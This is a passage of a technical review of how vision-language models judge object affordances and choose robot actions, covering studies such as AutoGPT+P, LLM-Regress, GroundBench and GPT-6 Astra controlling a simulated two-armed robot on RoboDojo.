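Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy trace the difficulty to what people write down. People often write about sitting on chairs, but hardly anyone writes that a chair's legs point up when its seat points down. Giving a model images did not reliably fix this. When shown an upside-down chair, a VLM called BLIP attended to the legs, the right part of the image, but still answered that they pointed down. When shown a glass standing on an upside-down jar, BLIP linked the word "lid" to the top of the jar, where the lid normally is, although the jar's base was now at the top.

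Questions with several objects stacked in unusual ways were the hardest. LLaVA 1.6, the best of the VLMs, got 10 of 15 wrong with every image it saw. A robot that unloads a dishwasher often meets arrangements like these. It has to turn an upside-down mug over before filling it, and a plan that assumes the opening is on top would pour coffee onto the base.

A 2026 model would probably do well on the text questions, but it is less clear how well current systems handle an unfamiliar arrangement on a real table. *Benchmarking Affordance Generalization with BusyBox* (2026) introduced a physical test box with modules that researchers can rearrange. Two strong VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T-N1.6, struggled to apply what they had learned about affordances to new versions of the box, even though the researchers had collected demonstrations on it. VLAs produce motions as well as judgements, so this result doesn't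 show whether the judgements or the motions were at fault.

### Seeing that a cloth is dirty

COAT described the state of every object in words, but a robot has to infer it from camera images, in which a clean cloth can look very much like a slightly dirty one.

*STATUS Bench* (2025) tested whether VLMs can recognise an object's state and notice when it changes. Without training for the task, many open-weight models did no better than chance. Training on a new set of 13 million examples brought open models to about the level of Gemini 2.0 Flash, an already fairly old closed model.

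*ADAPT* (2026) tested the same problem in planning, using instructions that don't mention that an object may be unavailable. Without extra training, LLaVA was poor at judging whether a cloth was clean or a microwave was in use. The researchers trained it on separate examples and gave it two reference pictures along with the current view, one of the object in a usable state and one in an unusable state. The model then only had to decide which picture the current view resembled. This is a sensible fix for a known list of appliances, but someone has to supply two pictures for each kind of object.

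### Robots without hands

Yaseen and colleagues compared two sizes of gripper, but many robots have no gripper. In *Assessing VLM-Driven Semantic-Affordance Inference for Non-Humanoid Robot Morphologies*, Jones, Hauert and Santos-Rodriguez (2026) asked how well VLMs judge affordances for these robots. The question matters more now that one general model can control several kinds of robot.

The researchers described six robots, all cylinders 30 cm wide and 50 cm tall that move along the floor. Each had one ability: scooping, pushing, lifting, cutting, picking or collecting. The base is a real robot called DOTS, but the attachments existed only in the descriptions, so the study tested judgements rather than actions. For comparison, they also described a humanoid with two arms, two legs and "the same capabilities as a human".

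The data covers 100 kinds of object, from books to metal rods. People labelled 774 appearances of these objects, 246 in video from real robots and 528 in generated video and images. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 each received an image and a description of a robot, then listed the objects in view and what that robot could do with them. The researchers repeated everything five times.

The measure was the F1 score, which falls both when a model misses a correct affordance and when it adds a wrong one:

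**F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + wrongly added + missed)**

If a robot can push ten objects, and a model lists four of them plus one that the robot can't push, F1 is 8 / (8 + 1 + 6) ≈ 0.53. For the humanoid in the study, Claude averaged 0.53, GPT-5 0.51 and Gemini 0.36. For the six other robots, Gemini scored highest, with 0.50.

Missed affordances were much more common than wrongly added ones, for every model and nearly every robot. With the humanoid, the models often listed more typical human actions, such as throwing a tennis ball or squeezing a stuffed toy, and left out pushing, which the researchers were looking for. These answers are reasonable, since a humanoid can throw a ball. The scoring counted the omission of pushing as a miss, even though the answers didn't rule it out.

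The models gave far fewer of these human-like answers for the six other robots. When a model left something out for these robots, it usually listed no action for the object. The body descriptions clearly helped, although they also revealed part of the answer. The pushing robot's description, for example, includes the word "push", whereas the humanoid's names no action.

The exceptions were two robots whose abilities came with awkward conditions:

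| Robot | Condition in its description | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scoop | The object weighs under 1 kg and is at most 30 cm wide | Among the better results |
| Push | It pushes forwards, and the object can be larger and heavier than the robot | Among the better results |
| Lift | The robot has to get underneath the object | GPT-5 and Claude wrongly included objects on the floor |
| Cut | The object is made of paper, plastic or wood | All three models added unsuitable objects, such as a golf ball and a screwdriver |

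The lifting robot is a good test of whether a model applies a condition or just recognises a verb. People often lift things off the floor, but this robot can't, because it has to get underneath an object to lift it. Only one kind of object in the data met that condition, so a model could go wrong on nearly every object in view. Gemini avoided most of these mistakes. The cutting errors are less clearly mistakes, because golf balls have plastic covers and many screwdrivers have plastic handles.

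For a real robot, a wrongly added affordance is usually worse than a missed one, because acting on it may damage something or get the robot stuck, while a robot that misses an affordance may just do nothing. The models' caution is therefore fairly safe, but it leaves some of the robot's abilities unused, especially in unfamiliar settings. Scores were higher for food, litter and sports equipment than for construction materials. In a quick extra test on the real video, adding a simple description of the task raised the average score for the non-humanoid robots by 0.03 to 0.1.

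The form of the question probably explains some of the misses. In their work on AutoGPT+P, Birr and colleagues compared ways of getting affordances for 70 kinds of object from GPT-4. When GPT-4 picked an object's affordances from a list, it found 67% of the correct ones. With a separate yes-or-no question for each affordance, it found 95%, but 22% of its yes answers were wrong. Breaking complicated questions into simpler ones and combining the answers with fixed logic reduced the share of wrong yes answers to 13%, while GPT-4 still found 91% of the correct affordances. GPT-5 and the others might have missed less if asked in the same way, though this would have required many more questions.

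### No glass, so a cup

A planner can use affordances to decide what to do when the requested object isn't there. AutoGPT+P does this in two ways.

Its planning rules refer to objects by their affordances rather than their names. A single placing rule covers every object that can support others, so the planner doesn't need separate rules for trays and shelves. The language model writes only the goal, such as a cup being in a person's hand. A classical planner then works out the steps by searching through the conditions and effects of each action.

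At this stage the planner takes the robot's body into account again, using a list of skills for each robot and person. If the robot can't open a milk carton, the planner can give that step to a human. Human help carries a penalty of 1,000 and the robot's own actions a penalty of 1, so the planner requests help only when necessary. But the skill list is as coarse as the affordances. The planner treats a robot with the skill "grasp" as able to grasp anything graspable, including a mug too wide for its hand.

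The second way is an explicit search for a substitute:

1. The system looks up the affordances of the missing object.
2. The language model picks out the ones that matter for the task.
3. The system drops every object in the scene that lacks any of these.
4. It finds the rarest of the relevant affordances in the scene, and the language model chooses the remaining object most similar to the missing one in that respect.
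5. If nothing suitable remains, the language model names the best replacement directly.

Birr and colleagues compared this with asking directly for a replacement, over 30 scenarios. With the steps, GPT-3.5's success rate in scenes with 70 objects rose from 33% to 80%, and GPT-4's rose from 67% to 80%. The gain was large for GPT-3.5, the weaker model, but GPT-4's was only four scenarios out of 30 and could be chance.

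One of the trials on a physical humanoid shows the whole process. Someone says "Give me a glass" before the robot has looked at the table, which holds a coffee cup and a closed milk carton. The robot explores the table and finds no glass, so the system chooses the cup as a substitute. Both the cup and the carton hold liquid, but only the cup is designed for drinking, so the filter in step 3 probably ruled out the carton. The language model writes the goal that the cup should be in the person's hand. The planner produces three actions: grasp the cup with the left hand, move to the person and hand it over.

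When the request was "Bring me a glass", the system wrote a different goal, with the cup in the robot's hand and the robot next to the person. Substituting a cup for a glass was fine, but the goal was wrong because a robot following that plan would walk over and stand there holding the cup. The system would also have treated the task as done, so this case counts as a "false belief of success" as well.

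When given the request "I want a glass of water", the system replaced the glass with the cup and the water with milk. It planned for the person to open the carton and the robot to pour milk into the cup, and the researchers counted this plan as correct. Milk is a good match by affordances alone because it is a drinkable liquid. It may satisfy someone who is thirsty, but not someone who can't digest milk or who wants to fill an iron. In COAT's terms, milk passes on general use but can fail on context. When the request was "I want a cup of water", the system got stuck looking for a replacement for the coffee cup, even though the cup was on the table.

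The researchers tested four kinds of task, each worded five ways, and the system planned 15 of the 20 requests correctly. In the main text, the researchers attribute most failures to false detections and poor grasps, but only one of the five failed requests listed in the appendix came from a detection error. The other four were planning errors, such as choosing the wrong table to clean. None of the five came from a wrong affordance. Execution failures were separate, and the researchers restarted the trial when one occurred. They used no real liquids, to protect the robot.

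Since the affordances belong to whole classes of objects, the system treats a cracked cup or one lying on its side like any other cup. The substitution is therefore reliable only if the cup is a normal one. The system also assumes that every action succeeds and doesn't make a new plan if one fails.

Giving a language model the affordances doesn't help by itself. When GPT-4 planned how to carry out SayCan's instructions without a classical planner, adding the affordances to its prompt lowered success from 66% to 59%, possibly because they took up almost half the prompt. Success rose to 78% with the classical planner, and to 98% when the system also detected errors in the goal and had GPT-4 correct them.

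### Asking only when the answer matters

AutoGPT+P needs affordances for every class of object in advance. Liu, Pesaranghader and colleagues (2025), in *Open-World Planning via Lifted Regression with LLM-Inferred Affordances for Embodied Agents*, built LLM-Regress, which infers an object's affordances only once it has found the object and needs them.

It starts from the goal and works backwards, leaving blanks for objects it hasn't seen. If the goal is a clean plate, the last step must be to clean the plate with something. The robot has to be holding the plate to do that, so it first has to pick one up. The plan becomes "find a plate and something that can clean it", which works in any kitchen that has both.

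In one simulated task, the agent had to heat an egg and put it in the garbage can. It visited stove burners, cabinets and a fridge before it found an egg on a countertop. The system queried GPT-4o only after this search, asking which of the 25 known fixtures could heat an egg. GPT-4o chose the microwave, and the agent picked up the egg, heated it and threw it away. If the microwave had failed, the system would have recorded the failure and asked again, which AutoGPT+P cannot do.

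Liu and colleagues used three simulated tests, all in text. ALFWorld is a standard set of household tasks. ALFWorld-Afford adds more ways to heat, cool and clean things, and its new tasks need at least two such abilities. Tabletop-Afford is about what can go on top of what, such as a cup on a tray but not on an apple. They ran LLM-Regress with different sources of affordances, and these are the success rates:

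| Source of affordances | ALFWorld | ALFWorld-Afford | Tabletop-Afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so any action may apply to any object | 12% | 5% | 21% |
| GPT-3.5 | 91% | 73% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 81% | 83% |
| Correct answers supplied | 100% | 98% | 100% |

This is unusually direct evidence that a planner benefits from a language model's commonsense, because the rest of the system stayed the same. Correcting GPT-4o's remaining affordance mistakes would have raised its success by 4 points on the easiest test and 17 on each of the others.

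In the researchers' own breakdown, wrong affordances account for only 22%, 35% and 51% of the failures on the three tests, and much of the rest comes from not finding the right objects or misreading descriptions. But supplying correct affordances removed nearly every failure, so those other problems were not independent of wrong affordances. Wrong affordances probably contribute to them by wasting steps. The agent has 50 steps in the household tests, so if it tries the wrong appliance first, it may run out before it has looked everywhere, and the failure then counts as poor exploration.

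Some of the wrong answers were also wrong only in the simulator. GPT-4o sensibly proposed cooling bread on a plate, but the simulator didn't allow it. In the original ALFWorld, only a microwave heats things, so heating something in a pan on the stove would also have counted as a mistake.

LLM-Regress asks about objects by name, as in "microwave 1", so it can't tell a broken microwave from a working one until the agent tries them. A failed attempt does little harm in a text simulation, but in a real kitchen the first one might ruin the food or the microwave.

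### Trying a new tool in simulation first

Newer work on tools tries to catch such mistakes earlier. In *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026), a robot that can already use one tool looks for another object that could do the same job in pulling, scooping and reaching tasks. The robot also has to adapt its movement to the new object's shape. AutoGPT+P avoided this by relying on ready-made models of the objects it handled.

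In *A²-VLA* (2026), an AI agent works out which part of a tool performs the task, tests that judgement on other tools in simulation and revises it before a physical robot uses it. To pick up a ring, for example, the robot looks for a flat or slightly hollow stretch near the tip of the tool and hooks the ring with it. To move a plate, it needs a part that can support the plate from below. Testing and revision improved the robot's performance. Starting from more varied tools also helped the agent find features that applied to new ones. This fits the idea that the shape of the particular tool in the gripper matters more than a name such as "hook" or "spatula".

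## GroundBench: whether models fail to find the part or do not know the action

When a VLM gives the wrong answer about a cupboard, it may have described the wrong part, or it may have found the door but failed to identify pulling as the way to open it. Adding a part detector before the model would help only with the first error, so it matters which error is more common.

### What an average of 0.396 hides

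*ManipBench* (Zhao, Raval and colleagues, 2025) tests 33 VLMs on 12,617 multiple-choice questions about robot manipulation. On questions about articulated objects (those with moving parts, such as doors and drawers), the models averaged 0.396, while guessing would score 0.25. People scored 0.990 on the subset of these questions that came from real robot recordings.

Small models account for much of that gap. The open models with fewer than 2 billion parameters did about as well as guessing or worse, and one of them scored zero on the real articulated objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.909 on the same questions. The models averaged 0.357 on dynamic tasks, which involved shooting a ball. That was lower than their average on articulated objects, which Sattigeri later described as the hardest category.

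The questions also contain some evidence about which step fails. Zhao and colleagues stated the task, drew candidate contact points on the photograph and laid a grid over it. In one type of question, the model first chose a contact point from four. It then received the correct point and chose the square where the movement should end. These are the percentages of correct answers for articulated objects:

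| Model | Contact point | End square | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 87.8 | 42.7 | 38.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.6 | 40.7 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o | 84.3 | 47.9 | 39.6 |
| Guessing | 25.7 | 28.7 | 6.3 |

People got both right 94.0% of the time. The stronger models usually chose the right place to touch the object but then moved it to the wrong place, which would count as a "wrong motion". The contact question may have been fairly easy, though. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it depended mostly on identifying the right object, so a model could often answer it without distinguishing a drawer's handle from its front panel.

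For eight of the models, multiple-choice scores correlated strongly (0.889) with how well the models chose actions for a physical arm. However, none of the seven robot tasks involved a door or a drawer. Five were standard tasks of picking up cubes and moving cloth, and the other two were harder versions of moving cloth.

### "Push" once in 64 answers

In September 2026, Sattigeri tried to separate finding a part from knowing what to do with it. The test used 19 articulated objects from GAPartNet, a collection of 3D objects with a type recorded for every part. A fixed rule assigned the correct action to each type: push for a button, pull for a door or drawer, and lift for a sliding lid. The models being tested were shown a computer rendering of each object with everything closed.

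Eight models took part: Qwen3-VL-8B, three from OpenAI and four from Anthropic. Each answered three versions of the question about every object:

- In the open version, the model decided which part to discuss and chose one of five actions.
- In the named version, the prompt specified the part and offered the same five actions.
- In the prose version, the prompt specified the part and the model described the action in its own words.

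On the open version, the models scored between 0.158 and 0.474, all below the 0.526 baseline of always answering "pull". They answered "push" once in the 64 cases where it was correct. From these scores alone, one might conclude that VLMs don't know that robots can push things.

The written answers suggested another explanation. The models' answers about picking up the camera counted as wrong because the scoring rule required the shutter button. The same thing happened with all eight objects that had a button to press, including remote controls, a printer and a keyboard. The models discussed parts such as the "camera body" or a "paper sheet", but never the button.

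When the prompt named the part, scores rose to between 0.684 and 0.947, and all eight models beat the constant baseline. GPT-5 went from 0.474 to 0.947. In prose answers, written without seeing a list of actions, the models described pressing for six to eight of the eight buttons, which rules out the list as the cause of the earlier failures.

Adding up the correct answers from all eight models shows where the improvement came from:

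| Objects | Open version | Part named |
|---|---|---|
| Eight with a button | 1 of 64 | 63 of 64 |
| Eleven with a door, drawer or lid | 48 of 88 | 60 of 88 |

Of the 74 extra correct answers, 62 were for buttons. For the other objects, naming the part helped much less, and the models still got almost a third of the answers wrong. Those errors can't be failures to choose a part, since the prompt named the part.

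Sattigeri concluded that part grounding was the main bottleneck in this test, and that VLMs could be useful for choosing actions if something else found the part first. Sattigeri called the named scores an upper limit, because a real detector would sometimes find the wrong part. Detection failures were common in *Pointing-VLA* (2026), where even the best of the models trained to point located the useful part in only 57.3% of images, and GPT-4o did so in 10.2%.

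### A question without a goal

The open version never specified the robot's goal. A robot should hold a camera's body to move it, but press its button to take a photograph. Without a goal, both answers are reasonable, and it seems harsh to count holding the body as a failure to find the part. The label "wrong part" applies only when the part doesn't serve the goal.

Jones and colleagues mainly studied non-humanoid robots but included a humanoid for comparison. They had a similar problem with the humanoid, because the models listed sensible actions but often not the one being scored.

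A fairer test would state the goal without naming the part, as in "take a photograph with this camera". Neither of Sattigeri's studies includes such a test, but other results suggest that models would do much better on it. Given a task, GPT-4o and a vision model outlined the right part in 95.0% of OVAL-Grasp's trials on uncluttered tables, and the stronger models in ManipBench chose the right contact point more than 80% of the time. Those tests used different objects, and few of the parts were as small as a shutter button, but the results still cast doubt on the open scores as a measure of how badly VLMs find parts.

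The first study also had the models point to places in the images. On photographs of 28 tools, only three of the eight models were clearly closer to the correct point, on average, than a program that always pointed to the centre, and on the 19 rendered objects none were. Sattigeri treats this as further evidence of weak part grounding, and it probably is for the photographs. On the renderings, a model planning to pick up the camera would have pointed to its body, so the result may partly reflect the same problem as the open question.

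### Six versions of one question

Naming the button directs the model's attention to a place in the image, but it also supplies the word "button", and most people could guess what to do with a button without seeing it. GroundBench, Sattigeri's follow-up, separates these effects by giving models the part's location and its name in different prompts.

The benchmark has six conditions. The first gives the model only the image, and the second adds the object's name. Each of the next two adds one more item to the second condition, either the part's location, as a box and a point given in coordinates, or the part's name. The fifth supplies both, and the sixth adds the type of joint and the axis along or around which the part moves. Each step adds one piece of information, so a change in the score should show how much that information helps.

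Three OpenAI models answered questions about the same 19 objects:

| Information in the prompt | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Object's name added | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Part's location, without its name | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Part's name, without its location | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Both name and location | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Both, plus joint type and axis | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
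| Always "pull" | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Giving the models the location did not improve their choice of actions. None beat the constant baseline, though GPT-5 tied with it at ten of 19 objects. The models could repeat the location they were given. Their own points fell in the right place for 84% to 100% of the objects, compared with 21% for a fixed point.

The name was enough for all three models to beat the baseline. But for these 19 objects, the name determines the answer. Every button needs a push, every door and drawer a pull, and the one sliding lid a lift. A program could score 100% without any image by looking up each name's action in a short table.

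GPT-5 got ten answers right with the location and 13 with the name. That gap is quite small, and the wording of the test can change GPT-5's score by more. In the first study, it got 18 of the 19 right when the prompt named the part. The drop from 18 to 13 is probably partly because GroundBench offered eleven actions instead of five, including "grasp", which was never correct for these objects. The other two models are stronger evidence that the name matters more, since they each got five right with the location, but 14 and 13 with the name.

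### Why a location might not help

If a model is given a box around a shutter button and still can't output the right action, it may not recognise what is inside the box. The way GroundBench presented the location could also have caused the failure.

The prompt gave the box as numbers, which may be harder for models to use than a mark on the picture. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bel*, tested this with software that operates phones and computers. A second model judged which of several proposed taps was right, and it chose significantly worse when it received the tap's coordinates with the screenshot than when the tap was drawn on the screenshot. Their method of drawing each option also improved the choice of points in robot camera images. GroundBench might therefore have found a larger benefit from giving the location if it had drawn the box on the object.

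Some of the boxes were also approximate. Sattigeri could project the exact outline of the part onto the image for seven objects (six doors and a drawer). The other 12, which included the parts for which a precise location would have mattered most, had a box centred on a checked grasp point. For most of the buttons, the original 3D data placed the button in a different coordinate frame from the rest of the object, so an exact projection landed far from the button.

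### The same questions without the image

Sattigeri then repeated all six conditions without the images. If a model had been using the picture to work out the action, its score should have fallen. These are the correct answers out of 19 in the four conditions that gave information about the part, with the image and then without it:

| Information in the prompt | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 |
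|---|---|---|---|
| Part's location | 5 → 5 | 5 → 9 | 10 → 11 |
| Part's name | 14 → 11 | 13 → 12 | 13 → 17 |
| Both | 16 → 9 | 13 → 12 | 17 → 17 |
| Both, plus joint type and axis | 13 → 11 | 10 → 10 | 15 → 17 |

GPT-5 did no worse without the image in any of these four conditions, and it did better when given only the part's name. This fits the idea that it was matching names to actions. It may even have matched them better without an image to suggest other things a robot could do with the object.

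GPT-4o mini's results are harder to explain. With both the name and the location, it lost seven correct answers when the image was removed, although the name alone should have been enough. The image clearly affected its answers, but the reason is uncertain. The model also wrapped nearly all its answers in extra formatting that a more lenient program had to remove, and it answered each question only once, so some of the difference could be random. GPT-5 mini's scores changed slightly in both directions and support neither explanation.

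Results from other tests without images vary widely with the questions. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports that open models answered 40% to 69% of its basic questions correctly with the image, but only 5% to 9% without it. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), removing the images lowered accuracy by up to 60 percentage points on some tasks and barely changed it on others. Gemma 4 31B got every question right without images in a multiple-choice test about volume that had a fixed layout. VLMs can use images when they have to, but GPT-5's score in GroundBench is evidence that it didn't have to for these 19 questions.

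### When more information made things worse

Adding the joint type and axis lowered all three models' scores on the 19 objects, compared with giving only the part's name and location. On the 28 photographed tools, it lowered two models' scores from 1.00 to 0.93 and left the third unchanged. This is surprising because a robot that knows a part slides along a particular line has most of what it needs to move it.

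Sattigeri doesn't explain why the extra information failed to help, but the result isn't surprising. The part names came straight from the dataset and already included the type of joint, as in "hinge_door" and "slider_button". The axis may have been confusing. In the first study's data, each axis is relative to the object's own 3D model, so the same three numbers can mean different directions in the pictures of two different objects. If the GroundBench prompts used those numbers, a model had no obvious way to relate them to the picture.

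The experiment suggests that writing a joint's axis into the prompt didn't help these VLMs choose between a push and a pull. The axis can still be useful to a robot, because a controller that knows the frame of reference can calculate a path from it.

### Asking about another part of the same object

Many objects in GAPartNet have several moving parts, which GroundBench uses to check whether a model changes its answer when the question changes. The first prompt names one part, and the second names another part that is visible in the same image but needs a different action. An oven with a door and a button would be a suitable object, because the right answer changes from pull for the door to push for the button.

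Across 74 pairs of questions about 32 objects, GPT-4o mini gave the right action for the new part 66% of the time, GPT-5 mini 84% and GPT-5 86%. They repeated the action for the original part only 8%, 0% and 7% of the time, respectively. These results rule out the explanation that the models associate each object with one default action, such as pulling for an oven, because a model that did so would have failed this test.

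GPT-5 failed on all nine pairs in which the action changed from pushing to lifting, as it might between the button and the lid of a rice cooker. Its 86% accuracy corresponds to 64 correct answers out of 74, so it missed only one of the other 65 pairs.

GPT-5 gave the original action in five of the nine, which could mean that it was still answering for the button. But it chose "lift" only twice in 356 answers across the whole benchmark, and never in this test. It may be able to identify that lids come off upwards but still select another word from the list. A prose version of the question, like the one in the first study, would help to settle this.

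The high scores on the other pairs are also less informative than they look, because the second prompt names the new part. A model could switch from "pull" to "push" just from the word "button", without using the image. Sattigeri didn't repeat this test without images.

### Knowledge or association?

On the more optimistic reading, VLMs understand what the parts of objects do and only need help finding them. The prose answers support this. One described a button that moves inward "when pressed and springs back", which correctly explains how buttons work rather than just associating two words.

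The other reading is that the models have learned to associate "button" with "push" and "drawer" with "pull", and the object in front of them makes little difference. GPT-5's scores without images support this, as does the finding that location alone did not help. Sattigeri leans towards this explanation for much of the first study's improvement, but acknowledges that 19 objects are too few to tell how much it explains.

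The two readings overlap more than they seem to. Knowing that people push buttons is commonsense about affordances, and a robot can use it whether or not the model's answer is based on the particular button. For all 19 objects, the usual action for each part was the correct one, so the results could not distinguish a model that understood the object from one that had learned the usual action.

An open drawer would distinguish them, because the robot has to push it closed even though the part is still called a drawer. The same is true of a cupboard door without a handle that springs open when pressed. A model that relies on the name would answer "pull" in both cases, leading the robot to make a "wrong motion", an action that doesn't suit the object's state. All the GroundBench objects were closed, and pictures of open ones are among the additions Sattigeri has put off.

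Robots trained on demonstrations can also learn such associations. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that one VLA, GR00T-N1.6, followed 100% of instructions about position but 5% of those about colour. It had apparently learned to move down when it read the word "red", wherever the red object was.

GroundBench suggests that a robot's part detector must give the VLM the part's name as well as a box around it, because the models' knowledge of actions does not seem to be tied to what they see. OVAL-Grasp already names the part before looking for it, which suits this requirement. Relying on the name should usually lead to the right action for ordinary doors, drawers and buttons. It is riskier for parts that work in unusual ways, which is also where a robot would most need to rely on what it sees.

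### Measurement errors the author caught

Both studies went through several wrong results before reaching the published ones. The first study's original rule for grasp points gave pointing to the centre an almost perfect score. Claude Opus 5 scored perfectly under it, yet its average distance from the correct point was 0.0955 of the image diagonal, hardly better than the fixed centre point's 0.0968.

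Four of the 19 action labels were also wrong at first. Sattigeri had derived them from the geometry of each joint, treating anything that slid less than 0.02 units as a button. A keyboard key travelled 0.025 units, so the program labelled it "pull". Two drawers were labelled "lift" because their axes pointed along the vertical of the object's own frame, which was not the true vertical. Using the part types instead raised every model's score, so the wrong labels had made the models look worse than they were.

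GroundBench had errors of its own. In a pilot test with Qwen3-VL-8B, the scoring program and the model used different coordinate formats, which made the model's average error look like 0.54 when it was about 0.07. The part-selection score in the same pilot went from 1.00 to 0.00 and back to 1.00 as the scoring program changed. None of these three scores measured part selection, because the prompt had included the location and the model copied it exactly in all 50 answers.

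Comparing the results with a trivial alternative or drawing them on the image exposed errors that rereading the code had missed. This is a good reason to include constant baselines and tests without images in any benchmark of this kind, even when the scores look believable.

### Nineteen objects and the models left out

The small sample limits what anyone can conclude from GroundBench. Each object accounts for about five percentage points, and GPT-5's score of 53% with location alone has an uncertainty range of 32% to 74%. Each model answered each question only once. The 28 photographed tools add no evidence about choosing actions, because a program that always answered "grasp" would score 100% on them.

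The 1,068 answers in the main test cost $4.17, so cost was not the obstacle. Checking the labels and boxes takes much longer, and the benchmark includes another 600 GAPartNet objects that nobody has checked in this way.

The two studies also cover different models. The first included fairly recent ones, such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, but did not test any model without images. GroundBench included such a test but used only GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5, apart from the Qwen pilot. So there is evidence that naming the part helps the newer Claude models, but neither study tested whether they would do just as well from the name alone.

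Neither study tested a Gemini model or GPT-6 Astra. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) separately tested GPT-6 Astra's depth perception, ability to learn from demonstrations and use of touch, but they ran no test that isolated how the model chooses a part.

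## GPT-6 Astra in simulation: a general model that chooses every motion

GroundBench tested models' answers about parts, but the models did not control a robot arm. In autumn 2026, several teams had GPT-6 Astra and other general models control one. The models chose each gripper position from camera images, with no robot training or learned skills to call on. Astra usually had no object detector, unlike GPT-4 in the tests by Kwon and colleagues, so it had to work out positions from the images.

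### One turn of the loop

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, ran a large test on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 tasks for a simulated robot with two arms. In robotics, a policy is whatever chooses the robot's next action, and it is usually a network trained on robot data. Here the policy was an unmodified language model. Each turn went as follows:

1. The model receives three camera images, one from the robot's head and one from each wrist, along with the position, angle and opening of both grippers.
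2. It names a target for one or both grippers, in metres and degrees, with a short note explaining the move. Anything it leaves out stays as it is.
3. Ordinary software rejects targets that are out of range, works out how the joints should turn and moves the arm.
4. The next images arrive, with a report of how far the gripper ended up from its target.

The model had 100 turns per attempt. It received no depth measurements or object positions, and only the images from the last two turns stayed in its context. Unlike the trained policies in the comparison, it received a description of each task and of how RoboDojo scores it.

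A single target covers several of the steps between an object and a finished action. Suppose the model sends the left gripper to a point 82 cm up, turned by 90 degrees. That target implies a choice of object, part, place and direction of approach. If the gripper then closes on nothing, an engineer can't tell from the numbers alone which choice was wrong.

### Ahead of 40 trained policies

Astra succeeded in 22.48% of the 2,100 trials. The public leaderboard listed 40 trained policies at the time, and the best of them, DM0.5, averaged 19.34%. With the same interface and the same software moving the arm, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.88% of trials and DeepSeek-Flash in 1.92%, so the software can't explain Astra's lead over them.

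These are the success rates by type of task, in percent. The last column gives the success rate of the best of the 40 policies for each type, so its figures come from several policies.

| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | Best trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0 | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| Generalization to varied scenes | 30.5 | 11.0 | 17.0 |
| Memory | 38.7 | 47.4 | 47.4 |
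| Long sequences | 8.3 | 19.5 | 32.3 |
| Precision | 4.0 | 16.8 | 20.4 |

Astra's first place depends on the open-ended tasks, where every trained policy did poorly. Without that group, DM0.5 would have led Astra 23.7% to 20.4%.

Individual tasks differ even more:

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Best trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block | 60% | 0.7% |
| Arrange the largest number | 60% | 4.7% |
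| Solve an equation | 40% | 0% |
| Pour liquid into a cup | 4% | 42% |
| Insert tubes | 0% | 59.3% |
| Build a tower | 2% | 78.7% |
| Make a kong, a set of matching mahjong tiles | 0% | 90% |

Most of Astra's wins are on tasks where the hard part is working out what should go where. The T-shaped block is an exception because it takes repeated pushes. LLM+A is weak at these, so Astra's 60% is an advance in choosing where to push.

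### The right tile, but no success

The mahjong task shows the gap between understanding and execution most clearly. Zhang and colleagues describe an episode in which Astra correctly identified the tile that matched its opponent's play. But it failed all 50 trials of the task, while one trained policy succeeded nine times in ten.

Other failures came from lifting to the wrong height, approaching at the wrong angle or correcting a movement too late. While building a tower, Astra reached for the next block and knocked over the blocks it had already stacked. This was a "wrong motion" because the choice of block was sensible but the path left too little clearance. When trying to grasp an object from a conveyor belt, Astra closed the gripper after the object had moved on.

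In *AgentRoboCritic*, Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026) counted failures like these across 12 benchmarks. They had Astra write down what each movement was meant to achieve, then used it again to check the result against that note. Its verdicts agreed closely with human labels on a test set of 400 actions. Only 0.2% of the failed actions involved the wrong object, category or order, and the share was at most 3.3% on any benchmark. Failed grasps were the most common problem overall, but poor alignment was the main problem in tasks with a tight fit, and collisions were the main problem in cluttered scenes.

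The 0.2% includes only wrong choices that contradicted Astra's own note, so it is less impressive than it sounds. If Astra had announced that it would pick up the wrong bowl and then done so, the action would not have counted. Zhou and colleagues saw a mistake of this kind when Astra had to take a bowl out of a drawer but reached for one on top of the cabinet. A grasp at an unsuitable part of an object could also count as a failed grasp rather than a wrong choice. Astra evidently acts on the objects it names in its notes, but the count doesn't show how often it chooses the right part to hold.

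### Same model, better software

Zhang and colleagues describe the failures as limits in "physical commonsense", meaning an implicit sense of contact, force and clearance. They caution that their results can't separate missing physical knowledge from poor perception or a poor interface. Astra had only colour images, so it had to estimate every distance. It could name only one target at a time, which may be the wrong way to control a smooth pour even if the model understands pouring.

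In *JustRUA*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested the interface by keeping Astra and the RoboDojo tasks the same and changing the harness, the software that connects the model to the robot. They used 111 episodes covering all 42 tasks. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it, and the score gives partial credit for unfinished tasks.

| Change to the harness | Score | Success rate |
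|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.7 | 22.5% |
| Keep every image from the episode | 34.7 | 27.1% |
| Stop each motion after 20 control steps | 38.0 | 31.0% |
| Add compact readings from the robot, including its grip | 39.8 | 33.3% |
| Add depth estimated from the colour images | 42.4 | 35.4% |
| Let the model calculate 3D positions with code, with no limit on turns | 50.3 | 43.3% |

The 22.5% success rate comes from the full set of 2,100 trials and the others from the smaller set, with one run each, so the small gains could be chance. The total gain is too large to be chance and amounts to about a quarter of the original failures. A lack of physical knowledge in Astra can't have caused those failures, because the model never changed.

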